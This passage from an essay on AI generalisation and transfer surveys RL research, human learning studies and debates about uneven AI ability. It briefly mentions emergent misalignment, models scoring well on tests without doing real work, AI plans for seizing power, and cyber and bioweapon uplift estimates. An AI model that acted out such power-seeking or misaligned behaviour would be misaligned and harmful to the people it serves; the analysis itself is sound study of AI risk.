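These experiments suggest that base models improve more than other models outside the trained subject because they have the most to gain from any training. Once a model can reason step by step and finish its answers, further training in mathematics seems to improve its mathematics, often improve its programming, and affect its other abilities unpredictably. The comparison is rough, since the models also differ in size, maker and pretraining.

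### Which subjects benefit?

Cheng, Hao and colleagues tested transfer between six subjects. They trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on 3,000 examples each of mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, simulation (working out what a program will do without running it) and questions about tables. The models improved at mathematics, programming and science after training in almost any of the six subjects, but they improved at logic, simulation and tables mainly after training in the subject itself. A copy trained on all six did about as well in each subject as a copy trained on that subject alone, or better.

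In a zebra puzzle, the solver gets clues such as who lives next to whom and has to work out the whole arrangement. A model trained on all six subjects, including zebra puzzles, scored 39.4% on new ones. Two models that other teams trained from the same base, mostly on mathematics, scored 1.0% and 0.6%. Both were excellent at competition mathematics, which seems to require the same careful deduction.

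Harder training material can make transfer worse. Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained one copy of a model on mathematics problems of mixed difficulty and another mainly on hard ones. The second copy scored higher on AIME problems (21.7% against 15.8%) but lower on writing short programs (73.1% against 82.3%).

They suggest that pretraining explains the division between subjects. The web has a lot of mathematics, programs and science, so the model already has much relevant ability for training to bring out, but it has seen few zebra puzzles. This is plausible, but they could not check it because Alibaba has not published the training data. Their procedure also slightly favors finding transfer, since for each run they kept the version of the model with the best average score across all the tests.

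Transfer can run in one direction only. In *Breaking Barriers*, training in knowledge-based subjects improved mathematics but not the knowledge-based subjects themselves. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trained models to pick the best of several candidate answers. Practice on mathematics answers made them better at picking programs, but practice on programs helped little with mathematics. One likely reason is that a faulty program can pass an incomplete set of tests, so training sometimes rewards the model for picking a faulty program. If so, the direction of transfer depends on how accurately answers are graded, and may be weak evidence of which subject is more fundamental.

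Games are a more distant kind of training. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 simple games in which the model sees a map made of text symbols and chooses one move at a time. They trained two more copies by the same method, one on 100 mathematics problems and one on 100 programming problems. They then tested all three copies and the untrained model on 3,100 puzzles of 31 kinds, including algebra, geometry and graphs. The untrained model solved 56.0%, the programming copy 59.0%, the mathematics copy 62.3% and the games copy 63.5%.

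Here too, the mathematics copy showed most of the improvement that the games copy did. The games copy scored only 1.2 points higher, and with one training run of each kind, another attempt could easily reverse the order. Training on games also didn't help with everything. On competition mathematics, the games copy scored 78.4%, against 78.6% for the untrained model. On two tests of repairing real software, scores went from 9.6% to 7.2% and from 8.0% to 8.9% after training on games, and neither change was statistically significant. This is roughly what Thorndike would have expected, because short logic puzzles have more in common with simple games than software repair does.

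Sometimes a model does much worse when only the size of the problem changes. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) trained three small models on puzzles that require finding the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. After training on small grids, one model scored 44 points lower on large grids than on small ones. After training on large grids, it scored only 14 points lower on small grids than on large ones. On a standard set of puzzles of the same general kind, none of the three models scored above 3.5%.

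### New ability, or better use of an old one?

It is harder to tell whether training gave a language model a new ability than whether a person has learned to juggle, because a model can fail a problem once and solve it on the next attempt. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If the model could solve a problem at least once in a thousand attempts before the training, the ability was in some sense already there, and training only made it more reliable.

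After training in mathematics, the Qwen model in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* solved 33% of the 2024 AIME problems on a single attempt, up from 16%. But the share it solved within 1,024 attempts at each problem fell from 90% to 83%, so training had slightly narrowed the range of problems it could solve. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle that was not part of the training, the share solved within 1,024 attempts rose by contrast, from 34% to 51%.

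The BoxNet result is one of the better candidates for an ability that spread, but it doesn't prove that training created anything new. A model that solves a puzzle once in 10,000 attempts has about a 90% chance of failing 1,024 times in a row. If training raises its success rate to one in 100, it will almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,024 attempts. The puzzle would then be counted as newly solved, even though the model could already solve it on rare occasions before training.

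Cheng, Huang and colleagues explain both results with a simple theory in which a model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Training makes the model drop the strategies that did not earn rewards and keep the others in the same proportions relative to each other. This change carries over to any new problem that the model treats as similar, whether or not it helps there.

For example, suppose an untrained model uses strategy A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and always carries them out correctly. A and B work equally well on the mathematics problems in training, and C doesn't work. After training, the model no longer uses C, so it uses A 62.5% of the time (0.5/0.8) and B 37.5%. On a new problem that only A can solve, its success rate rises from 50% to 62.5%. On one that only C can solve, it falls from 20% to zero. The same training can therefore produce both transfer and forgetting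 without teaching the model a new strategy.

To see whether real models behave this way, the researchers compared 16 answers from the trained Qwen model with 16 from the untrained one on each of 240 questions. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, as the theory predicts. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that the untrained model had not used in its 16 attempts. Those strategies may be new, or the untrained model may just use them rarely.

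Some of the improvement in other domains comes from finishing more answers within the length limit, not from better reasoning. Tests usually limit the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) a model can write and count an unfinished answer as wrong. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 released models with the models they started from. All 20 had trained on competition mathematics, nearly all with little or no physics. At the token limits used in training, they scored an average of 4.6 points higher on physics problems. Yang attributes 1.7 points to finishing in time and 2.6 to being right more often on problems that the original model could sometimes solve or had not always finished. The remaining 0.3 points came from problems that the original model had finished eight times and got wrong every time, after subtracting the cases where the reverse happened.

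Finishing an answer matters much more when the token limit is tight. Yang picked out the problems on which the trained models finished more often and scored higher at a limit of 4,000 tokens. On those problems, the trained models scored 68% and the original models 44% at that limit, but the original models scored 80% when the limit was 64,000 tokens. A habit of reaching an answer sooner will help in any subject, so on a test with a strict limit it would look exactly like far transfer.

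Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model in a pair had solved. About five of these (3.5%) still appeared to show new abilities after Yang generated more answers or read the solutions. With only eight attempts, this method could miss rare abilities in either model, so the true number of new abilities could be lower or higher.

Memorization is another complication. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of the text of questions from MATH-500 (the MATH500 benchmark above). The model accurately completed the rest of the text for more than half of them, so it had almost certainly seen those questions in pretraining. Newer Qwen3 models gave similar results. If training on chat requests improves a model's score on questions it has already seen, it may have improved the model's recall rather than its mathematical ability.

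*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by using models whose entire training, including pretraining, the researchers designed. Reinforcement learning could add real ability, measured by success within 128 attempts, but only on problems slightly harder than those in pretraining. It added nothing on problems that pretraining had already covered or that were far too hard. A skill could also transfer to a new context, such as the same kind of problem with a different story, but only if pretraining had included at least a little of that context.

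*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reaches the compatible conclusion that later training could not add missing skills unless it lasted about as long as pretraining. The paper recommends mixing reasoning examples into pretraining from an early stage. Narrow training therefore seems to improve other domains mainly where broad training has already taught the relevant skills. Most of these experiments used short training runs and models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. The largest AI companies train at a much larger scale and publish much less about their results.

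### Behaviour can spread further than skill

The most dramatic case of narrow training with broad effects changed a model's behaviour without making it more capable. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of programs with hidden security flaws. The model then gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to programming, for instance that AI should enslave people. It could already write hostile text, and the training made it more likely to do so. Later work finds that this effect has limits much like those on skill transfer. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the spread as broad but uneven. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues measured how similar each test question was to the training examples in the original model's internal representation. Answers tended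 to be worse on questions closer to the training examples, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and bad behaviour across 12 combinations of model and training data. Emergent misalignment matters for safety whether or not skill transfers, but it isn't evidence that skill does.

### What the breadth of the newest models shows

By late 2026, general-purpose models could do a wide range of tasks. OpenAI reports in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) that in October its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, and it got 49 of the final answers right. Most of the problems would take a world expert up to a day. An engineer used the same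 model to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours, according to AFP's *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026).

The same model can also play games it was not built for. Creus Castanyer and colleagues had it play Craftax, a long game of exploration and survival, and it earned 51.4% of the maximum reward in its only attempt. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test on which the best models had scored under 1% when it came out in March. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, gives that figure for a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup the score was 70.3%. (Zvi Mowshowitz quotes both results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026.)

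Here one system does many different kinds of difficult work, so the failure of far transfer in people doesn't prevent a machine from being broad. But we can't tell from a system's breadth how it became broad. A model could do well in physics because training in mathematics improved its physics, as in the deep world, or because its developers also trained it on physics, as in the contingent world.

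It also doesn't help much that the physics problems were unpublished. The model hadn't memorised the answers, but it may have practised thousands of similar calculations. Physics also uses a lot of mathematics, so some transfer between the two would hardly be far. Developers had eight months to prepare for ARC-AGI-3 after its release. The gap of almost 30 points between the two setups shows that a score depends on both the model and the software around it, and that engineers can raise it without the model learning anything more.

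The ciphers are the most suggestive of these cases, because a company probably wouldn't pay for much training in Napoleonic codes. But solving them mostly requires reading old French, knowing the history, writing programs to test guesses and not getting bored, and models have practised the first three at length. To learn whether practice at one of these skills improved the others, we would need to compare GPT-6 Astra with an otherwise identical model trained without that practice, and OpenAI has not published such a comparison.

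## How far does the evidence on people carry over to AI?

A successful lawyer who wants to become a doctor still has to go to medical school. In *Training AI will take longer than you think* (Wyclif's Dust, 2025), David Hugh-Jones argues that AI will probably face the same problem. He thinks neural networks could do anything that people can, but only with the right training. Learning to predict text gives a model much explicit knowledge, the kind that people write down. Most jobs also depend on what Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge, which people reveal only by doing the job. Hugh-Jones argues that a model needs reinforcement learning on the job itself to pick up most tacit knowledge, and that suitable data are scarce.

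On Hugh-Jones's view, the early success of language models was misleading because web text covers so many subjects at once. Nobody knows how much a lawyer's tacit skills would help a model to practise medicine, or even whether a town planner's skills in Leeds would be enough in Bristol. But people spend years specialising, so Hugh-Jones expects AI to master fields slowly, "one by one".

This argument is stronger than the four-step one because it doesn't deny that general ability exists. Hugh-Jones separates "cognitive AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which can reason and learn as well as a person, from "economic AGI", which can do every job as well as a person. Even a brilliant person has to learn a new job, and the same might be true of a machine more intelligent than any person.

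One detail may already be out of date. Hugh-Jones put reinforcement learning at 1% or less of current training. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that companies reportedly spend more computing power on reinforcement learning than on pretraining. (The two figures may measure different things, since reinforcement learning uses a lot of computing power for each example.)

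The bigger problem is that a career change involves two separate abilities, using old skills in the new job and learning new skills quickly. Knowing contract law won't help the lawyer much with anatomy, but the lawyer can become a doctor within several years, which no chimpanzee could do in a lifetime.

### What the human experiments left unchanged

Thompson and colleagues trained people on the memory game for about 13 hours. A 25-year-old has been awake for roughly 146,000 hours, so the training added less than 0.01% to a participant's waking experience. It did not change the basic design of the brain or the way it learns.

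AI developers can change all of these things, starting with the design of the network. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from work on text but also handles images and sounds and can control robots, as Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) points out. Developers can also change how the network learns, as they did by adding reinforcement learning to pretraining, and give it far more training than any person could get. They now pretrain models on trillions of words, and someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 23,000 years to read one trillion.

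Breadth of training may matter as much as the amount. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Patel in *We are near the end of the exponential* that the first GPT model learned from a narrow range of literary text and was not very good at predicting other kinds. Models began to generalise with GPT-2, which learned from a wide range of web pages. Given a list of house sizes and prices, such a model could roughly continue the pattern, although it had never seen that exact task. GPT-2 was also larger and learned from more text, so the improvement can't be attributed to breadth alone.

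A failed four-week course is therefore weak evidence about what AI training can achieve. But some of the differences favour people. Sutskever says that current models generalise "dramatically worse than people". A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, and a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's training data but understands it more deeply. If this is right, Hugh-Jones's comparison is too favourable to AI, because people can at least learn new fields from little data.

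### Practice, schooling or evolution?

People disagree about which kind of human learning AI training most resembles. The answer matters because practice, schooling and evolution have affected people's abilities very differently. The best match depends on the stage of AI training.

| Kind of AI training | Closest human comparison | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on one kind of problem | Practice | A model can attempt far more problems |
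| Pretraining on a broad collection of text | Schooling, plus part of evolution | A model starts from random numbers and reads far more |
| The search for better designs and learning methods | Evolution | Engineers choose what to aim for |
| Learning from examples in a prompt | A few days on the job | The model usually retains nothing afterwards |

Sutskever illustrates the first row with two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel agree that the second student will probably have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models are like the first. His comparison fits the uneven results of training small models on mathematics. But the second student was evidently more talented to begin with, so the example doesn't show that long practice makes anyone narrower.

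Pretraining is more like school than like cognitive training, and school does raise people's scores on many different tests. The essay *Limits to Learning* compares pretraining to the way people copy what earlier generations worked out. Generations of Romans never invented a number system with a zero, but a modern child learns one in a few years. A learner can gain a great deal by imitation without being any more inventive than the Romans were.

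The comparison with school fails at the start of learning, because a child's brain already has regions connected to the eyes, ears and muscles, while a language model begins as random numbers. Amodei therefore places both pretraining and reinforcement learning somewhere between evolution and learning within a lifetime. Sutskever sees some similarity between pretraining and each of these, but doubts that it has a real human counterpart.

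Evolution is the most encouraging comparison for anyone who expects general AI. As Forethought notes, it shaped human brains for hunting on the savanna, and the same brains can learn string theory. No training study has produced nearly as broad a change. But evolution has also produced a huge number of species that can't learn string theory, so the human case shows that a general learner is possible, not that one is easy to produce. Engineers have an advantage over evolution because they can test a learning method on distant tasks and discard it if it fails.

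The failures of memory training are most relevant to the first row of the table. They are a reason to doubt that more training on one kind of problem will make a model good at everything. They are much less relevant to pretraining on a wider range of text, and almost irrelevant to the invention of a better learning method.

### A general ability to learn special skills

In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong (2014) questioned whether general intelligence is as useful as people who worry about AI assume, since programs had mastered chess and won *Jeopardy!* without it. Armstrong also argued that g is only a correlation between people's specialised abilities, and that AI systems need not have the same correlation.

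To show how specialists could win, Armstrong imagined AI systems with social, spatial and scientific abilities, each scored from 0 to 100. A system's power is the product of the three scores, so a very low score in any ability greatly reduces it. Suppose the following systems are equally hard to build.

| Social, spatial and scientific ability | Power |
|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 1,000 |
| 20, 20, 5 | 2,000 |
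| 100, 5, 5 | 2,500 |

The most specialised system is the most powerful. Armstrong adds that specialists might be hard to combine. If combining a (100, 5, 5) system with a (5, 100, 5) system produced only a (21, 21, 5) system, its power would be 2,205, less than the 2,500 each had alone. These numbers are invented, so they show only that such a world is possible. Armstrong still believed that general AI was possible and the most worrying kind.

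Wei Dai, a commenter on the essay, objected that if specialists are so much better, evolution should have filled the world with them. Instead, one species learns to do hundreds of different jobs, including chemical engineering and programming. Armstrong replied that most animals are highly specialised, and that people became powerful slowly, by building on what earlier generations knew. This slow build-up explains why people took so long to get to chemical engineering, but not how they can do it at all without a special instinct for it, which was Dai's point.

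Another commenter accommodated both sides by suggesting that the closest thing to a general intelligence module may be a "skill acquisition module", which can produce specialised skills for particular fields without being intelligent about everything. The reference entry *general intelligence* defines the term similarly. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but a person can learn to do either, and can imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure inside.

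A learner can be general in this sense without any transfer between fields. Suppose Anna needs 100 hours to learn any new field, Ben needs 10,000, and knowing one field never helps either of them with another. If we teach them both law and then test them on medicine, neither will know any medicine. The test won't show a difference between them, even though Anna could learn a hundred fields in the time Ben needs for one.

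Failed transfer is therefore evidence against generality as stored skill, where what someone learns in one field also works in others, but not against generality as learning ability. To measure learning ability, we would have to teach Anna and Ben medicine and see how long each of them took.

Few of the human trials tested whether training improved later learning, since most tested people immediately after training. The most relevant exception is the Mainz trial, in which the benefit for geometry grew over a year of lessons, but one trial is not enough to show that training can improve people's learning ability.

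### What experts know

Research on experts supports Hugh-Jones up to a point. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, reviews evidence that expertise consists largely of mental representations specific to a field. An experienced firefighter who recognises a typical garage fire knows at once what to look for, what will probably happen next and what to do. A novice has to reason it out, and often does badly because they don't know which details matter. Poor transfer of skills is unsurprising, since a firefighter's representations are no use to an architect.

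Sotala expects AI systems to need representations of this kind too. That makes it unlikely that a machine could become an expert in a new field without learning about it, however intelligent the machine is. But the learning might still be fast.

People develop expertise through practice with good feedback. Weather forecasters become good at their work because they face the same task repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. Intelligence analysts face a different situation each time and may never find out. The psychologist James Shanteau lists them, along with stockbrokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists, among the professions in which experts tend to perform badly. If AI depends on feedback in the same way, the order in which it masters fields may depend more on how easily someone can check the answers than on how similar the fields are. Its rapid progress in mathematics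 and programming fits this prediction.

Feedback doesn't always require new experience. Chess players spend more time studying old games than playing. They guess a grandmaster's next move, look it up, and try to work out what they missed. An AI system can study many games at once. By Sotala's rough estimate, AlphaGo had trained for a year when it beat Lee Sedol, who had been a professional for some twenty years.

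*Limits to Learning* objects that Go is a special case. A program can generate as much data as it needs by playing against itself, because the rules fully describe the game. No one can simulate the rest of the world so well. Sotala acknowledges the difference but points out that the internet holds vast records of human conversation, against which an AI could check its predictions. These records are of limited use for learning to persuade people, because they show how people reacted to what was said but not how they would have reacted to something else. Sotala also expects that physics would require new experiments.

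Some people do well in many fields without being experts in any of them. In a forecasting tournament that Sotala describes, the best participants, known as superforecasters, predicted events such as missile tests and changes of government more accurately than professional intelligence analysts with access to classified information. One of them, Bill Flack, had to estimate the chance that tests on Yasser Arafat's remains would find polonium. He first read up on whether polonium would still be detectable after so many years, then listed the ways it could have got there.

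The superforecasters had a general method for finding out what they needed to know, and enough background knowledge to use it. This is further evidence that learning ability can be general even when expertise isn't. The evidence is limited, though, because the tournament tested only forecasting, and a few hours of reading can improve a forecast but can't teach a skill such as playing the violin.

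### Breadth without transfer

A person's time limits how many fields they can learn. If each takes 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work, a hundred fields would take five hundred years. A company could train a hundred copies of a model at the same time, each in a different field. If it could then combine what the copies learned in one model, it could make any number of copies that knew all hundred fields, even if skill in one field never improved skill in another.

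Patel raised the possibility with Sutskever that copies of a model could learn different jobs across the economy and pool what they learned, which people can't do because they can't merge their minds. Patel suggested that the resulting model would in effect be superintelligent, even if it never improved its own software.

When Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained one model on six subjects together, it generally did at least as well in each as a model trained on that subject alone. This result doesn't support the assumption in Armstrong's example that specialists lose most of their ability when combined, though the models were small and six subjects are far from a whole economy. Combining specialists in one model might still fail, but a company could then have them work together, as people with different professions do.

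In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel complains that AI companies "bake in" skills separately, for instance by paying other firms to build practice environments for web browsers and Excel, and argues that a system that learned as people do wouldn't need this. Amodei replies that such training is meant to cover a wide enough variety of tasks for models to generalise, as happened with pretraining. Amodei also thinks a model's knowledge might be broad enough to make it better than people at everything, even without better learning. Patel and Amodei disagree about how much transfer there is, but a model could become very broad whichever of them is right.

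Hugh-Jones makes the good counterpoint that companies can't train a model in every field if the data don't exist. Much tacit knowledge has never been recorded, and many firms won't share what they have. Forethought estimates that recording a thousand people in each job for four months would give AI about 300 years of experience of that job to learn from. Current models would probably need much more. Forethought answers that AI systems will first become extremely good at AI research and then invent a method that learns from as little data as people do.

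Patel has come to a similar view. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says current models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. But in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, because AI systems will soon do AI research as well as the best people.

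This route to broad ability doesn't depend on far transfer in the usual sense. The system that does the research could remain bad at medicine, as long as it can design another system that learns medicine quickly. Chalmers similarly replaced H with H′, the capacity to build systems that have H. But a learning method developed mostly on software and mathematics might not work in a hospital or on a building site. Forethought thinks it would, because learning methods have often carried over to new fields when the trained networks did not. Those examples are encouraging, but none involved learning a whole profession from as little experience as a person needs.

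### Which steps of the argument survive?

The first step of the sceptical argument, that training in a narrow skill doesn't raise people's general ability, is defensible only for short courses of practice on one kind of task.

The second step is that there is no single general ability that training can raise. This doesn't follow, because the trials hardly tested people's ability to learn new fields. Whether a machine has or could have such an ability depends on how engineers design and train it.

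The third step is only partly true, because only some arguments for AI risk assume a single general ability. The evidence from people does little to show that this assumption is false of machines. So the final step, that the arguments fail, doesn't follow.

Hugh-Jones's version still raises a narrower doubt. Someone who argues that a model with superhuman programming skill will also be superhuman at persuasion has to explain where the skill at persuasion will come from. It could come from transfer, from separate training in persuasion, or from a new system that learns faster. The experiments in which mathematics training helped small models with some subjects but not others are better evidence of how likely transfer is than any study of people playing memory games.

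## What happens to the risk arguments if AI ability is uneven?

An AI system has uneven ability if it is far above human level at some tasks and below it at others. Even people who expect AI to surpass humans in every field usually agree that today's systems are uneven. Many of them expect the weak areas to catch up soon after AI systems take over AI research.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, tells this story in detail. AI systems automate programming, then AI research, and the automated researchers build systems that can do everything else. According to *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026), Kokotajlo and colleagues expect AI to be "vastly better than the best humans at every cognitive task" within a year of the full automation of coding. In Chalmers's terms, skill at AI research is G and every other skill is an H.

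### Skills that need practice

Reed accepts that AI may soon automate AI research and that superintelligence is possible, but doubts that the first will quickly lead to the second. The argument has five steps:

1. An AI system can't get good at most things without practice.
2. AI companies don't have the data their systems would need to practise most things.
3. A system that learns from less data won't solve this, because for most tasks the right data don't exist at all.
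4. Simulations can't replace the missing data.
5. So most skills will come only from using AI throughout the economy, which is slow and expensive.

The first two steps resemble Hugh-Jones's argument about tacit knowledge, but Reed adds evidence from how AI companies work. Mechanize, a firm that builds training environments, says each one takes one engineer a week and is meant to fix one failure in a leading model. This suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't improve everything at once, which fits the mixed results of training small models on mathematics.

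The internet has plenty of text about most kinds of work, but little of it records someone doing the work. Programming is an exception because a program is text, so a model that learns to predict programs also learns to write them. A model trained on text about negotiations mainly learns to write about negotiations. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

One reason to doubt that simulations would help is that automated researchers can't easily tell whether a simulation teaches a skill they don't yet understand. They would have to rely on tests, and a system can improve at a test without improving at the job. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing software, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that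 AI graders accept.

The other reason, which Reed associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that some facts don't exist until people make choices. Nobody can look up how customers will react to a new product if the customers don't know yet.

This second reason is strongest for business and politics. Whether a drug slows Alzheimer's disease, one of the essay's examples, doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. Researchers would still have to test the drug on patients, but they wouldn't have to deploy AI in thousands of shops and schools first.

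### Why Patel changed his mind

Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would have estimated that superintelligence was most of a decade away. In November, he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months.

Some of the evidence comes from inside Anthropic, where METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, spent three months. METR concluded that progress there on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Patel also cites Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, in which Claude led over 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains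 that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Progress in mathematics influenced Patel more. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. By late 2026, a model had taken 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that these abilities matter less in AI research, where companies mainly want to know whether a new method works. Trying a huge number of ideas and combining existing ones may be enough.

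That is a good reason to expect AI to automate much of AI research, but Reed's objection is about what happens afterwards. The closest reply, in a later discussion where Patel answers critics, has three parts.

First, improvements in learning methods tend to be general. Companies developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming problems, and the models proved useful for much else. Second, researchers can test learning ability without testing any particular job. They could measure how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen, or whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 can work out general relativity. Third, Patel finds that training data have improved mostly through better filtering and artificially generated text. Machine learning researchers can do that work without expertise in any other field.

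The third part is the weakest, because better filtering can't produce records of negotiations that nobody wrote down. The second is the most useful. Reed asks how researchers in a data centre could tell a good learning method from a bad one without a varied set of real problems, and unfamiliar video games are at least varied. But players get quick, clear feedback on how well they are doing, unlike people working in a hospital or handling a diplomatic crisis.

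### How long would the practice take?

Even if most skills require experience in the real world, a system that learns fast might not need much of it. Suppose a skill takes 20 rounds of trial and feedback to learn, and each round takes six months because results arrive slowly. Learning it will take ten years, and extra copies of the system won't help if each round depends on the results of the last. A method that needs only two rounds would take one year. If feedback arrives within a day, even the 20-round method needs only 20 days.

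Reed is probably right that automated AI research wouldn't produce every skill at once inside a data centre. But the argument doesn't show that the delay would be long, especially in fields with quick feedback. A reader commented on the essay that companies are already using AI wherever it is easiest to do so. If the experience models gain from this use is varied enough, they might suddenly get much better at generalising, as some networks do after long training.

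It is also uncertain whether AI can automate all of AI research, which includes choosing what to study as well as getting results. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements of how well models do this kind of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models continued to improve rapidly where a computer can check the answer, but were weaker where the task required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

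METR (2026) reached a similar conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2. It judged the model a substantial improvement on checkable tasks but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also found a gap in general office work. The study tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index.

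These weaknesses could disappear quickly, but experts disagree about how soon. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo gives a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. The researcher Ege Erdil gives it about 20%. Both think this is likely enough that the world needs a plan.

### What would an AI need to overpower people?

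*Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, an essay in the newsletter AGI Friday, argues that a sufficiently able AI could overpower humanity even if there is no single scale on which it is above us. Chimpanzees may be smarter than people in a few specific ways, but people can irrigate deserts, eradicate diseases and drive a car on the moon, and chimpanzees survive because people let them.

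The essay also quotes a parody called "On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines". Its imaginary sceptic argues that "human-level largeness" is meaningless because height, volume and weight are different measures, and that any machine will be larger than people on some and smaller on others. This is obviously a poor reason to think a machine can't be bigger than a person.

The parody is a good answer to the claim that AI and human abilities can't be compared at all, but not to the claim that AI may lack an ability it would need to be dangerous. A large balloon has more height and volume than a person, but it won't hurt anyone it lands on because it weighs too little.

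The essay defines artificial general intelligence as AI that is at least as capable as people in every way. Its comparison with chimpanzees implies that an AI could be dangerous without meeting that definition, since people overpowered chimpanzees without being better at everything.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists six abilities that would be especially useful to an AI for gaining power: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. Chess and video understanding aren't on the list. An AI might not need all six, because it could pay people to do some of the work or use one ability to gain another.

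Whether an AI's weakness protects people depends on whether the AI can work around it. Suppose a plan for taking power requires hacking, making money and persuasion. An AI has a 99% chance of succeeding at each of the first two and a 10% chance at the third, so the plan has just under a 10% chance of working. But if another plan requires only hacking and making money, the chance rises to 98%.

A commenter on the AGI Friday essay argues that AI systems will probably learn to avoid things they do badly, just as people turn on the light before walking into a dark room. But a system that attempts something very big will run into some problems it is bad at. The commenter concludes that AI could still be an existential risk, but that a real catastrophe would look stranger than the usual story in which an AI solves every problem.

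Poor judgement is among the more reassuring weaknesses that METR found, because strategy depends on judgement and an AI that plans badly can't easily plan around that weakness. The weakness may not last, though. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, an AI researcher, sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, unless development slows down.

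### One dangerous ability

Unevenness offers much less protection against misuse, since one dangerous ability can be enough. Models are already very good at attacking computer networks. The UK's AI Security Institute tests them on The Last Ones, a simulated attack with 32 steps. *How good is Mythos?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, was the first to complete all 32 steps, which it did in at least one of ten attempts. The model also solved a simulated attack on a corporate network that Anthropic said would take an expert more than ten hours.

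Helping someone make a biological weapon is less of a single skill, because the person has to get materials and do laboratory work as well as know what to do. A language model can't do the laboratory work itself, so how much it helps depends on what the person finds hard. Suppose an attack has three stages, and a novice has an 80% chance of completing each of the first two and a 5% chance of completing the third. The chance of completing all three is 3.2%. An AI that raises only the third figure, to 50%, makes the attack ten times as likely to succeed. An AI that only makes the first stage certain raises the total to just 4%.

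Safety testers can measure this effect directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes tests in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. The difference in their success rates shows how dangerous that help is, whatever the model's other strengths and weaknesses. AI companies' published safety policies name in advance specific capabilities that would be too risky without safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to create and use biological weapons. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August 2026 report also assesses each type of risk separately.

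### Forecasts that extend a single line

Many forecasts extrapolate the past trend in a single measure of AI ability. The best-known measure is METR's 50% time horizon. It is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. In 2025 METR found that the horizon for software and research tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months in 2024.

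This trend line mainly describes software skills, and other skills have followed different trends. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons in several fields from existing benchmarks.

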